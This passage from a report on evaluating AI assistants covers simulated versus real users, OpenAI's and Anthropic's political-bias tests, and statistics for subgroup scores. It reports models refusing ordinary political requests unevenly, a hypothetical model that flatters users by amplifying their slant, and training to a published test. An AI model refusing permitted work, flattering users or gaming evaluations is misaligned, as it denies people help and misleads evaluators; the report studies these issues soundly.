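| Age | Success, Standard English | Success, AAVE | Gap | Simulator error, Standard English | Simulator error, AAVE |
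|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 8.2 points | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 12.3 points | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 18.7 points | 14.5 | 20.5 |

Across all ages, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks with Standard English speakers and 39.4% with AAVE speakers. The gap remained significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. With simulated users, the agent succeeded on 50% of the same tasks. A company that tested only with simulated users would have predicted the success rate for Standard English speakers almost exactly, but overestimated the rate for AAVE speakers by more than 10 percentage points.

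The gap seems to grow with age, but the evidence is weaker. Only 22 AAVE speakers were 55 or over, compared with about 40 people in most other groups. A rough calculation that treats every conversation as independent gives a margin of error of about 17 points for the difference between the 18.7-point and 8.2-point gaps, so the growth could be due to chance.

The cause of the dialect gap is also uncertain. Race and dialect always went together in the sample, so the study can't separate their effects. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with people and attributed 62% of the failures to the user alone, compared with 40% for simulated users. Some participants may have misread the instructions for an invented order, a problem customers with real orders wouldn't have. The results come from one agent, now outdated, and one kind of task.

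Among people aged 18 to 34, the agent's success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, and the differences between countries were not statistically significant. The simulator's error was 18.9 points for both Indian participants and young AAVE speakers, compared with 13.0 points for young speakers of Standard American English.

Part of that error comes from the design, because the researchers sorted tasks by the results of five simulated runs. When all five runs of a task failed, bad luck was probably part of the reason, so people could be expected to do better on it. American participants succeeded on those tasks 31% of the time. This effect should be similar for all groups, so it doesn't explain why the simulator fitted some of them worse.

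Giving the simulator a more specific identity did not reliably help. Adding an Indian name and city lowered its error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but adding a Kenyan name and city raised its error for Kenyan participants by 8.6. Asking it to be less polite lowered its error for AAVE speakers by 4.9 points but raised it for Standard English speakers by 2.4. A persona can therefore make a simulated user less like the people it is meant to represent, and evaluators can detect this only by comparing the simulated user with those people.

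### When the simulated user changes the result

A test with no user is not a good substitute either. Chang and colleagues had participants answer exam questions with a chatbot's help, then compared the model's accuracy alone with its accuracy when people used it. Across 396 questions, the correlation was only about 0.45. If the two tests had measured the same thing, random variation would still have allowed a correlation of at least 0.88.

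The difference between a model's accuracy alone and its accuracy with users depended on the subject and the model. For GPT-4o, the difference was significant in maths and physics but not in moral reasoning. For the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, it was most notable in moral reasoning. In maths, people using GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone, while people using Llama did about as well as Llama alone.

Much of the loss came from how people asked their questions. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer to a question GPT-4o always got right on its own. GPT-4o had given the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations. Users often asked a related but different question, or left out information the model needed.

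An ordinary simulated user made too few of these mistakes and overestimated how well people would do. Training the simulator on real conversations raised the correlation between its results and those of real users from 0.41 to 0.63 for GPT-4o, and from 0.39 to 0.65 for Llama. But Llama's accuracy without a user already had a correlation of 0.61 with the real users' results on those questions, so for Llama the trained simulator was barely better than no simulated user.

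The choice of training conversations also matters. Suh and Chang (2026), in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, trained seven simulators that differed only in the collection of real conversations used for training. Each simulator gave two assistants the same 100 maths problems, revealing them in short messages. The table gives the assistants' success rates with four of the simulators.

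| Conversations used to train the simulator | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat, from a free public chatbot | 9.6% | 10.0% | −0.4 points |
| LMSYS, mainly from a model-comparison site | 18.2% | 17.6% | 0.6 points |
| ShareChat, from publicly shared chats | 26.8% | 22.0% | 4.8 points |
| ShareGPT, from shared ChatGPT histories | 24.8% | 14.4% | 10.4 points |

A developer choosing between the assistants would see no difference with the WildChat simulator and a clear winner with the ShareGPT one. Suh and Chang conclude that the simulator's training data affects which assistant appears better. Their results show more clearly that it affects the size of the lead than that it changes which assistant is ahead. Llama led in only one of 14 comparisons, seven in maths and seven in programming, and its 0.4-point lead was well within the margin of error.

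Deng and colleagues saw a similar effect when they changed the simulator in their travel tasks. One persona is a traveller who wants short replies and step-by-step planning. GPT-6 Luna, playing this traveller, expressed only 8.6% of the applicable needs on average across 19 tested models. GPT-5.6 Sol, playing the same traveller with Claude Opus 5.5 as the travel agent, expressed 67.1%, and Opus's task score was 14.8 points lower than with the neutral user. Only Opus was tested with Sol, so some of the difference may be due to Opus itself. Testing the same models with both simulators would show how much.

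## Even-handedness on political topics

An evaluator can check a maths tutor against the correct solution and an airline's agent against company policy, but a question such as "Should cities cap rents?" has no agreed answer, because people who accept the same facts can still disagree about what matters most. A rubric that gave points for saying yes would measure only whether the model's answer matched the rubric author's politics. User votes don't provide a standard either, since Arena's voters showed no clear preference for or against answers that take a side.

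Some researchers give models a political questionnaire and plot the answers on a chart. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that larger models usually scored as left-libertarian, but the result changed with the wording, language and answer format. A questionnaire also reveals little about the help people get, because few users ask a chatbot how strongly it agrees with a statement.

Evaluators can instead measure even-handedness, which means helping equally well with opposing political requests. For example, they can compare the help a model gives supporters and opponents of rent caps without deciding whether rent caps are a good idea. OpenAI and Anthropic both published tests of political bias in late 2025, but used different methods.

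### OpenAI's test of single answers

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics. The topics come from American party platforms (immigration, energy) and cultural disputes (gender roles, parenting). Each topic has five questions: one neutral, two with a mild liberal or conservative slant, and two emotionally charged. On immigration, the mild conservative question is about the biggest costs of an open border, and the charged one begins "Our country is being invaded".

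A language model, GPT-5 thinking, grades each answer for five kinds of bias.

| Kind of bias | What counts against the answer |
|---|---|
| Invalidating the user | Dismissing the user's view, for example by putting their words in scare quotes |
| Escalation | Repeating and amplifying the slant of the question |
| Personal opinion | Presenting a political view as the model's own |
| Asymmetric coverage | Leaving out a legitimate view when the user didn't ask for only one side |
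| Refusal | Declining a political question without a good reason |

The overall score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Among the older models, o3 scored 0.138 and GPT-4o scored 0.107. OpenAI reports that GPT-5 reduced bias by about 30%, which would put its score at roughly 0.097 if the comparison is with o3, or 0.075 if it is with GPT-4o.

These numbers are hard to interpret on their own. An average of 0.1 could mean that every answer is slightly slanted, or that one in ten is as biased as possible. OpenAI describes the bias as infrequent and mild. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity scored above zero. If they averaged 0.05, for example, a fall from 0.107 to 0.075 would remove more than half of the bias above that level.

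The models showed little or no bias on neutral and mildly slanted questions, and moderate bias on charged ones. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. This may reflect a real difference in how the models treat the two sides, but the liberal and conservative questions are not exact counterparts. The charged liberal question on immigration includes an accusation of government racism and a claim that children are dying, which may be more provocative than the conservative question's mention of an invasion. People from both parties could rate how charged each question is, which would help separate the two explanations.

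### Why so few real answers show bias

OpenAI also applied its grading method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of answers show signs of political bias. As OpenAI acknowledges, the figure is low partly because people rarely ask politically slanted questions. The arithmetic is:

biased share of all answers = political share of all answers × biased share of political answers

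OpenAI's post doesn't give the political share, but Anthropic has published one for Claude. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 5.75% of American conversations on Anthropic's chat service touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. The table assumes that ChatGPT has the same mix of questions as Claude, and shows how common bias could be within each group if that group contained all the biased answers. The last row uses an invented share.

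| Group containing all the biased answers | Share of all answers | Highest possible share that is biased |
|---|---|---|
| Politics in the broad sense | 5.75% | 0.17% |
| Elections and voting | 0.51% | 2% |
| Emotionally charged political questions | 0.1% | 10% |

A model could therefore give a biased answer to one in ten charged questions and still meet the 0.01% figure. The figure also depends on the date. On Election Day in November 2026, about 10% of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). If a model's rate of biased answers to election questions stayed the same, the share of all conversations containing such an answer would have been about ten times as large that day as in the earlier sample.

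### Anthropic's test of paired requests

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that compares the answers to two requests taking opposite sides, such as one on Democratic health policy and one on Republican health policy. The test has 1,350 pairs of requests covering 150 topics and nine types of task, including writing a persuasive essay, telling a funny story and evaluating evidence.

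Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded both answers on three criteria. Even-handedness, the main one, requires similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence in both answers. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score. The other two criteria are whether the answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refuses.

| Model | Even-handedness |
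|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Llama 4 also had the highest refusal rate, at 9%, while Grok 4 refused almost nothing. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, but in only 46% of its answers.

The Claude models ran with their usual system prompt, a set of standing instructions, including one to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt. Anthropic notes that system prompts can noticeably change the results, so part of Claude's lead over GPT-5 may come from the instructions.

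Anthropic also tested the grader. On even-handedness, Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs and with Opus 4.1 on 94%, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. Some of this agreement is expected by chance, because most pairs pass. If two graders each passed 90% of pairs at random, they would still agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them. Agreement between models also shows only that they apply the instructions consistently, not that Republicans and Democrats would consider the same pairs fair. Testing that would require graders from both parties.

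The GPT-5 and Claude graders differed most on Llama 4. According to a manual check in the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer said only that the issue was complex and disputed. Claude failed such pairs because that answer didn't give the user the help they asked for.

### One pair under both methods

The two tests can give opposite results for the same answers. Suppose one user asks, "Why do greedy companies get away with paying starvation wages?" and another asks, "Why do politicians keep killing jobs by raising the minimum wage?" The table applies the published criteria to three imaginary models.

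| Model's behaviour | OpenAI's method | Anthropic's even-handedness criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering: agrees angrily with both users, at equal length and with equally good evidence | Biased, for escalation and one-sided coverage | Pass |
| Uneven: explains both sides fairly to both users, but gives the first four paragraphs with studies and the second four sentences | Little or no bias | Fail |
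| Silent: politely declines to discuss wages with either user | Biased, for refusing | Depends on the grading instructions |

The flattering model treats the users equally but leaves both more certain and no better informed. Anthropic's measure of opposing views would detect this, but it is separate from the headline score. The uneven model's short answer has no fault that OpenAI's grader checks for, so the unfairness is visible only when someone compares the two answers.

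Even-handedness is harder to score when a model refuses to answer. Anthropic's criterion requires helpful answers to both requests. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras et al., 2026) adapted the method and counted two refusals as equal treatment. Under that rule, a model that refused every political request would score 100%, so an even-handedness score should be reported with a refusal rate.

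### Scores from 2026

Anthropic now includes the paired test in its system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Without a system prompt, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, compared with 94.9% for its predecessor, Mythos 5. Refusals fell from 5.1% to 2.1%. With the chat service's system prompt, Fable 5.1 scored about the same as other recent Claude models.

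If the score is the share of pairs that pass, the number of failures fell from about 69 to 23. Anthropic attributes the improvement to two types of request: funny stories that argue a political position, and attempts to persuade the user. If each type has 150 pairs and the whole improvement came from these two, Mythos 5 must have failed at least 46 of their 300 pairs. Its pass rate on them would then be at most 85%, well below its overall average of 94.9%.

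Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. In October, Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, also ran its own test with 36 pairs of mirrored prompts. Two judges from other companies passed Sonnet 5.5 on 35 and 36 pairs, and Haiku 5.5 on 34 and 35.

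That result is consistent with 99% but only weakly confirms it. A model that treated only 90% of pairs evenly would still pass at least 35 out of 36 about one time in nine. The site also repeated one request, for an email to a neighbour, ten times for each party. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna declined the Republican version seven times and the Democratic version once. One email can't show how Luna handles politics in general, but a failure like this could go unnoticed in a high average.

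### The same three topics in every model

Amayuelas and colleagues ran an independent test and reported the results by topic. They asked 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, to write pieces for and against a position on each of 14 topics in 16 languages. An LLM judge then compared the pieces in 12,318 pairs and rated 85.5% of the pairs even-handed.

Only 60% to 75% of pairs were even-handed on gender, immigration and climate change, compared with more than 82% on each of the other 11 topics. Every model did worse on those three topics than on the rest.

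When the judge found an imbalance, it favoured the supporting piece 11.5 times as often as the opposing one. The opposing pieces contained more hedging, and the models refused to write them nearly three times as often. "Supporting" meant supporting "migration flows" on one topic and "security measures" on another, so the supporting side was not always the left-wing one. Models may be better at arguing for things than against them, especially when the request is as odd as opposing "medical services", but that would not explain why gender, immigration and climate change stand out. American liberals usually take the supporting side on those three topics, so conservatives probably got the weaker piece more often.

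Refusals can't fully explain the lower even-handedness on the three topics, because four models that almost never refused were also less even-handed on them. The overall level of even-handedness is much less certain. Three judges from different companies gave estimates ranging from 86% to 97%, although they agreed on which topics were worst. Amayuelas and colleagues did not check the even-handedness verdicts against human graders.

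This result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 98.3%, since the models, languages, requests and judges were all different. But it does suggest what such an average could hide. Suppose a model scores 65% on three of Anthropic's 150 topics and 99% on the other 147:

(147 × 99% + 3 × 65%) / 150 = 98.3%

The system card for Mythos 5.1 gives no scores by topic, so readers can't tell whether the model's failures are spread across topics or concentrated on immigration. Anthropic's test has only about nine pairs per topic, so a single failure would lower a topic's score by about 11 points.

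### American topics and equal weights

Both developers' tests mainly cover American politics. OpenAI says early results suggest the same kinds of bias appear in other regions, but the amount of bias could differ.

As a second measure, Amayuelas and colleagues had each model write neutral pieces, which a statistical program placed on a scale between the model's own arguments for and against. If a model's neutral pieces on immigration sit closer to its supporting arguments in one language than in another, readers of the two languages get different versions of neutrality. Language, mostly in combination with topic, accounted for 62% of the consistent variation in where the neutral pieces fell, compared with 12% for the choice of model. The effect was largest on democracy and gender and smallest on renewable energy.

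However, the consistent part was only 12% of the total variation. The rest was between prompts on the same topic in the same language, so a single answer is very weak evidence of a model's position. Each language also had only one set of translated phrases, and a different translation might have shifted the results. Still, the finding is a good reason not to assume that a model that is even-handed in English will be even-handed in Thai.

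Equal weighting is also a problem because a dispute that few people care about counts as much as abortion or immigration. Anthropic acknowledges this and suggests that an ideal test might weight topics by their importance to the public. Weighting them by what people ask would give a different result. Anthropic found that users mostly wanted information during the 2026 midterms, but were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote on judicial races and ballot measures. A slanted answer could have more influence there, since voters usually know less about a local judge than about a presidential candidate. A test built around national party disputes would largely miss these questions.

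### Developers who test their own models

OpenAI and Anthropic each chose the topics, wrote the grading instructions and used one of their own models as the main grader. They also have an interest in the result. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic publicised its work on neutrality as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI".

Anthropic's best defence is that it released its prompts and grading instructions, so anyone can rerun the test with another grader or break down the results by topic. Two competitors also scored slightly higher than Claude in its first results. OpenAI's post includes only sample questions and simplified grading instructions, which are not enough to repeat its test.

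Releasing a test makes it easier to train for. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) generated 3,240 new pairs across the categories and task types in Anthropic's set and used them in an experiment to make a model more even-handed. Such training may make models fairer, but it may also teach them to write two matching essays without changing how they behave elsewhere. Anthropic's test uses one short request and one answer. A chatbot might treat a user who argues with it about abortion for 20 messages quite differently, and a score of 99% provides no evidence about that.

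### When the evidence favours one side

The most serious objection is that equal treatment can conflict with accuracy. Suppose one user asks for the evidence that human activity is warming the climate, and another asks for the evidence that it isn't. An accurate answer to the first user will be much stronger than an accurate answer to the second. The pair could therefore fail a criterion that looks for similar strength of evidence. The model could pass by overstating the weak case or playing down the strong one, but either would mislead someone.

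This limits how high a score should go. If the evidence clearly settled 5% of the pairs in a test and the grader failed every unequal answer, an accurate and fair model would score 95%. A model could score 99% only by presenting some false claims as persuasively as true ones. Whether this affects Anthropic's scores depends on how many of its 1,350 pairs are about settled facts and how the grader treats them.

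Both developers allow for the problem in their definitions. Anthropic wants Claude to remain factually accurate and to present several perspectives where there is no "empirical or moral consensus". OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where more than one legitimate view exists, and doesn't count factual disagreement as dismissing the user. These exceptions are sensible, but someone still has to decide which questions are settled and which views are legitimate, and people on opposite sides of a dispute often disagree about that.

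An evaluator can reduce the conflict between accuracy and equal treatment by separating factual claims from questions of value before the test. Whether a carbon tax lowers emissions is a factual question, so the evaluator can grade the answer for accuracy. Whether the reduction is worth higher fuel bills depends on values, so the model should give supporters and opponents equally good help with their arguments. When asked to evaluate evidence, the model should reach the conclusion the evidence supports, even if it favors one side. A funny story about a politician doesn't require evidence, so evidence can't justify a model's willingness to joke about only one party.

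Accuracy is also a weaker excuse for the climate results in *Clash of Languages* than it might seem. The models had to argue for or against "environmental policies", not debate whether the planet is warming. People who accept the science can still object to a policy's cost or its effect on jobs, so a model could have written a strong opposing piece without saying anything false.

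## How much data a breakdown needs

Anthropic's test of even-handedness has only about nine pairs of requests per topic, too few to show whether a model treats immigration less fairly than energy. Other breakdowns have the same problem, because a score from a few conversations depends heavily on which ones the evaluator picked.

### Margins of error

Suppose graders find 80% of the answers in a slice helpful. Another sample from the same slice would probably give a slightly different score. The usual 95% margin of error shows how far the observed score is likely to be from the true one:

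margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the observed share of helpful answers and n is the number of conversations.

| Conversations in the slice | Margin for a score of 80% |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25 points |
| 25 | 16 points |
| 100 | 8 points |
| 400 | 4 points |
| 1,600 | 2 points |

If a model scores 80% on 25 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for its true score runs from about 64% to 96%. Halving the width of that interval takes four times as many conversations.

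The formula also fails in small slices. If a model gives ten helpful answers out of ten, the margin is zero, even though ten conversations can't prove the model perfect. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that the 95% range contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which gives a range of 72% to 100% for ten out of ten. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, also recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no grades. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

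Groups shrink quickly when an evaluator combines attributes. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) give the example of a sample of 5,000 diabetes patients. It includes 2,689 women and 620 women over 80, but only 6 Hispanic women over 80. Of the 32 combinations of sex, age and race, 8 have fewer than 10 patients.

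A slice may also contain less information than its size suggests. Herlihy and colleagues analysed 4,282 speech recordings that came from only 105 speakers. Recordings of one person resemble each other, and so do conversations with one user. If each user contributes m conversations and the correlation between their grades is r, the effective number is:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

If 20 users supply 400 conversations, and conversations from the same user have a correlation of 0.1, the sample is equivalent to 400/2.9 = 138 independent conversations, and the margin of error grows from 4 points to almost 7. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) reports simulations of clustered questions in which the correct standard error was on average 1.4 to 2.1 times the one that ignored the clusters.

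### Detecting a gap between two groups

Suppose a model helps 84% of one group and 76% of another. An evaluator who wants to detect this gap has to choose two error rates. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of a false alarm when there is no gap. Power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a gap that exists. The number of conversations needed per group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

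The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. Detecting a difference between 84% and 76% takes a sample of about 390 per group. Detecting a gap half as large, between 82% and 78%, would take about 1,570 per group.

The country study by Sun and colleagues had very different numbers of questions in its three scenarios.

| Questions per group | Chance of detecting a fall from 84% to 76% | Gap near 80% that it would detect 80% of the time |
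|---|---|---|
| Recipes: 546 | 91% | 7 points |
| Landmarks: 140 | 39% | 13 points |
| Holidays: 38 | 14% | 26 points |

Only the recipes were numerous enough to measure a gap reliably. ChatGPT's 10-point gap on recipes had a margin of error of less than 5 points, while its 18-point gap on holidays had a margin of about 21 points.

Finding no significant gap doesn't prove that a model serves two groups equally well. Herlihy and colleagues found no significant differences between groups in how often a hospital model missed patients who needed extra care. But they concluded that the sample was too small to tell, because the margins of error were so wide.

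An evaluator needs less data when asking the same question under two names, because subtracting one grade from the other removes the effect of the question's difficulty. If the two grades have a correlation of 0.5, about 200 pairs would be enough to detect the fall from 84% to 76%. Comparing two models on the same questions has the same advantage. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined 40 such comparisons and found that a paired analysis typically needed less than half as many questions as an unpaired one. Pairing can't help with recipes from France and Benin, because those are different questions.

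An LLM judge can also make human grades go further. If people grade n of N answers and the judge grades all of them, the human grades are worth more by a factor of:

1 / (1 − r²(1 − n/N))

Here r is the correlation between the judge's grades and the human grades. If r² = 0.4 and humans grade 100 of 1,000 answers, the factor is 1.56, so the estimate is as precise as one from 156 human grades alone. Arawjo considers a judge with r² below 0.2 too poor to use.

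This gain depends on correcting the judge's errors with the human grades. Arawjo found that tests on uncorrected judge scores produced too many false alarms. On rating scales, the risk was highest when agreement with people was 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers usually call almost perfect. This is probably because a consistent judge adds little noise, so even a small bias towards one group looks significant.

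### False alarms

Suppose an evaluator tests whether each of 20 models does better or worse in each of 53 categories than it does elsewhere. That makes 1,060 tests. At the 5% significance level, about 53 of them would look significant by chance even if no model had any strengths or weaknesses.

The standard corrections require stronger evidence from each test. They use the p-value, the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference. The Bonferroni correction divides 5% by the number of tests, so with 1,060 tests a result counts only if its p-value is below 0.05/1,060 = 0.000047. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%.

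The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies:

p ≤ 0.05 × rank / number of tests

Every result up to that rank counts as significant. On average, no more than 5% of those results should be false alarms.

To compare the costs, suppose 60 of the 1,060 tests involve a real gap between 84% and 76%, with 390 conversations on each side. If the tests are independent, the evaluator should expect roughly these results:

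| Correction | Real gaps found, out of 60 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 50 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 18 | 1 |
| Bonferroni | 6 | Almost always 0 |

Without a correction, more than half of the reported gaps are false. With a Bonferroni correction, nearly all are real, but the evaluator misses 54 of the 60 real gaps. Finding 80% of the real gaps with Bonferroni would take about 1,200 conversations per group instead of 390. An evaluator who named five important comparisons in advance would need about 580 per group.

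Published results show the same effects on a smaller scale. When Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models, at least one of the six comparisons looked significant 19% of the time. A Bonferroni correction reduced that to 4.2%. With six real models and 1,497 questions, 5 of 15 differences looked significant, and 3 remained significant after the same correction. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) reports 166 tests, 77 of which were significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. About four of those could be false positives, and the method can't identify which.

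The evaluator also has to decide which tests to count together. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy* treats all 166 tests as one set, while *Incoherent Values?* (2026) corrects separately for each model. In the example with 20 models, a separate Bonferroni correction for each would leave each model with a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the whole table would have about one. That may be acceptable to someone interested in a single model, but not to someone searching the table for the most striking weakness.

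### Shrinkage

Corrections for multiple tests don't change the scores themselves, and the most extreme scores in small slices are usually more extreme than the true values. If a model's true score were 80% on each of 20 topics, with 25 conversations per topic, its lowest observed score would average about 65%, and using that as a worst-group score would suggest a serious weakness where there was none.

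Shrinkage pulls each score towards the overall mean, more strongly when the slice is small:

estimate = w × slice score + (1 − w) × overall mean

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here τ is how much the true scores typically vary between slices, and σ is the standard error of the slice's score. To estimate τ, the evaluator measures how much the observed scores vary and subtracts the variation that sampling error alone would produce.

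Suppose the overall mean is 80%, slices typically vary by 5 points, and a slice of 25 conversations scores 60%. The standard error, calculated from the overall mean, is σ = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 25) = 8 points. The weight on the slice's own score is then 5²/(5² + 8²) = 0.28, and the estimate is 0.28 × 60 + 0.72 × 80 = 74%. A larger slice with the same score would move less toward the overall mean.

| Conversations | Observed score | Weight on the slice's own score | Estimate |
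|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 60% | 0.28 | 74% |
| 100 | 60% | 0.61 | 68% |
| 400 | 60% | 0.86 | 63% |

### Three methods from 2024

The direct estimate is the slice's own average. It has no systematic error if the sample is random, but it is very noisy in small slices. Three methods published in 2024 are meant to improve on it by using information from other slices.

Structured regression, the method of Herlihy and colleagues, predicts each group's score from its attributes. The inputs are the groups' scores and sizes, attributes such as age and sex, and other facts that might explain a difference, such as how often patients had been in hospital. The model also has a separate term for every group, so it can reproduce the direct estimates exactly. The program chooses the coefficients that minimise:

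Σ (predicted score − observed score)² / σ² + λ × Σ |coefficient|

The first part gives more weight to groups with precise scores. The second part penalises every difference between groups, so the model keeps a difference only if the data support it well. Setting λ to zero gives the direct estimate, and a very large λ gives every group the same score. The program hides part of the data and picks the λ that best predicts the hidden part.

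On the diabetes data, this method was much more accurate than direct estimates for groups of 25 or fewer, and its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower. Simpler kinds of shrinkage did about as well. Herlihy and colleagues warn against interpreting the coefficients, which were too unstable to show why a group scored badly.

*Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations* (Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues, 2024) uses an empirical Bayes method that replaces the overall mean in the shrinkage formula with a prediction for each slice. The prediction uses the text of the questions, the tested model's confidence in its answers, and which model and task the slice involves. The method trains a predictor on half of the slices and applies it to the other half, then swaps the halves. It relies more on the predictions if they are accurate and otherwise stays close to the direct estimates.

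Across a range of question-answering benchmarks, the method's squared error was on average 30% lower than that of direct estimates and 20% lower than that of the predictions alone. Direct estimates would need about 43% more questions to achieve the same 30% reduction. With exactly 10 questions in every slice, the typical reduction was 19%, equivalent to having about 12 questions per slice. On one set of text-generation tasks, where most slices were already large, the method increased the error.

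The confidence intervals also have 95% coverage only on average across slices, which is a weaker guarantee than usual. Intervals could meet it by always containing the true score for 19 topics and never containing it for the twentieth. An evaluator who cares about one particular topic therefore can't rely on its interval.

SureMap (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) needs only each group's average and size and an estimate of how much individual results vary. It treats the score of, say, women under 25 as the sum of a general level, an effect of being a woman, an effect of being under 25 and an effect of the combination. A formula called Stein's unbiased risk estimate predicts the error for any assumed sizes of these effects. SureMap picks the sizes with the lowest predicted error, so it doesn't have to set any data aside.

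SureMap can also use results from other organisations that have tested the same system. In a test on census data from 50 American states and territories, sharing results roughly halved the error in a typical state, about as much as quadrupling the data would, but increased the error in two states. On speech recognition, the error fell by a factor of 2 to 3.5. SureMap lost its advantage over the other methods when a few results were extreme outliers.

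SureMap's largest gains came from extra data that the other methods didn't have, and a 30% cut in squared error reduces typical error by about 16%. These figures therefore don't show that SureMap is several times better than empirical Bayes. When Khodak and colleagues compared methods on the same data without sharing, SureMap beat structured regression on hospital and census records, but on speech it did about as well as simple shrinkage.

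### What newer work has added

*Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) combines shrinkage with information about individual questions, such as an LLM judge's grade or the share of earlier models that answered correctly. The paper's program uses this information to improve each slice's direct estimate, then shrinks the result towards a prediction for that slice. It can also pull related slices, such as two kinds of maths problem, towards each other.

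They tested it on a Microsoft model's answers in 34 task types, with about 27 graded answers in each. Direct estimates had a typical error of 8.2 percentage points. The full method reduced this to 5.9 when given data on how hard each question had been for earlier models, an improvement that would otherwise take nearly twice as many graded answers. Shrinking the estimates towards the overall mean barely helped, probably because accuracy varied widely between task types. In the formula above, if slices varied by 20 points instead of 5, a slice of 25 would keep 86% of the weight on its own score.

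Kawano and colleagues also studied real conversations from the PRISM dataset, which they divided into 63 combinations of model and conversation type. With a tenth of the users' satisfaction ratings, the best method had a typical error of 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 2.5 for direct estimates. They also give a procedure for choosing between methods using only the sample, which repeatedly hides part of the sample and corrects for the noise in that part. In their worked example, the procedure ranked seven methods in the same order as their true errors.

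Another approach uses human grades from other slices to convert the judge's scores into likely human scores, then corrects the result with the few human grades from the slice itself. Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata (2026) take this approach in *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* and prove that, in large samples, it beats existing corrections only if the relationship between judge and human scores is not a straight line. Grades from other slices therefore add nothing if the judge scores every answer 10 points too high, but they can help if, for example, it gives terrible answers low scores but gives good and excellent answers the same score.

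### How shrinkage can hide a badly served group

Suppose a company requires a score of at least 70% for every group, and its model helps only 60% of users in each of three groups. Under the earlier assumptions, the group with 25 conversations would get an estimate of about 74% and pass, while the groups with 100 and 400 conversations would get about 68% and 63% and fail. The smallest group would pass only because the company has so little data about it.

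Khodak and colleagues warn that SureMap is biased towards "less disparity" and could make a model seem fairer than it is. Shrinkage reduces the average error across slices, but it can increase the error for an unusual group.

Simulations can hide this problem. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) compares two methods of estimating school test results, one that shrinks estimates strongly towards the overall mean and one that relies more on similar groups. In the simulation, the groups with three pupils or fewer were all Native American or Pacific Islander, and their true scores were set near the overall mean. Strong shrinkage was therefore bound to do well for these groups, and its average error was 6.8, compared with 19.3 for the other method. It would have done badly if schools had been failing those pupils and their true scores had been far below the mean.

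Small groups are not always close to average. In the PRISM conversations, the slices with the fewest ratings also had the lowest satisfaction. Shrinking a slice's estimate towards a prediction for that slice is safer than shrinking it towards the overall mean, but only if the prediction is good. If the prediction comes from a judge that overrates answers in a rare language, the estimate for that language could also be too high.

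An evaluator should therefore show the direct and shrunken estimates side by side, each with its margin. In the example, either the direct estimate of 60%, with a margin of 16 points, or the shrunken estimate of 74%, with a margin of about 8 points, would be a reason to test the group further.

### Sampling small groups more heavily

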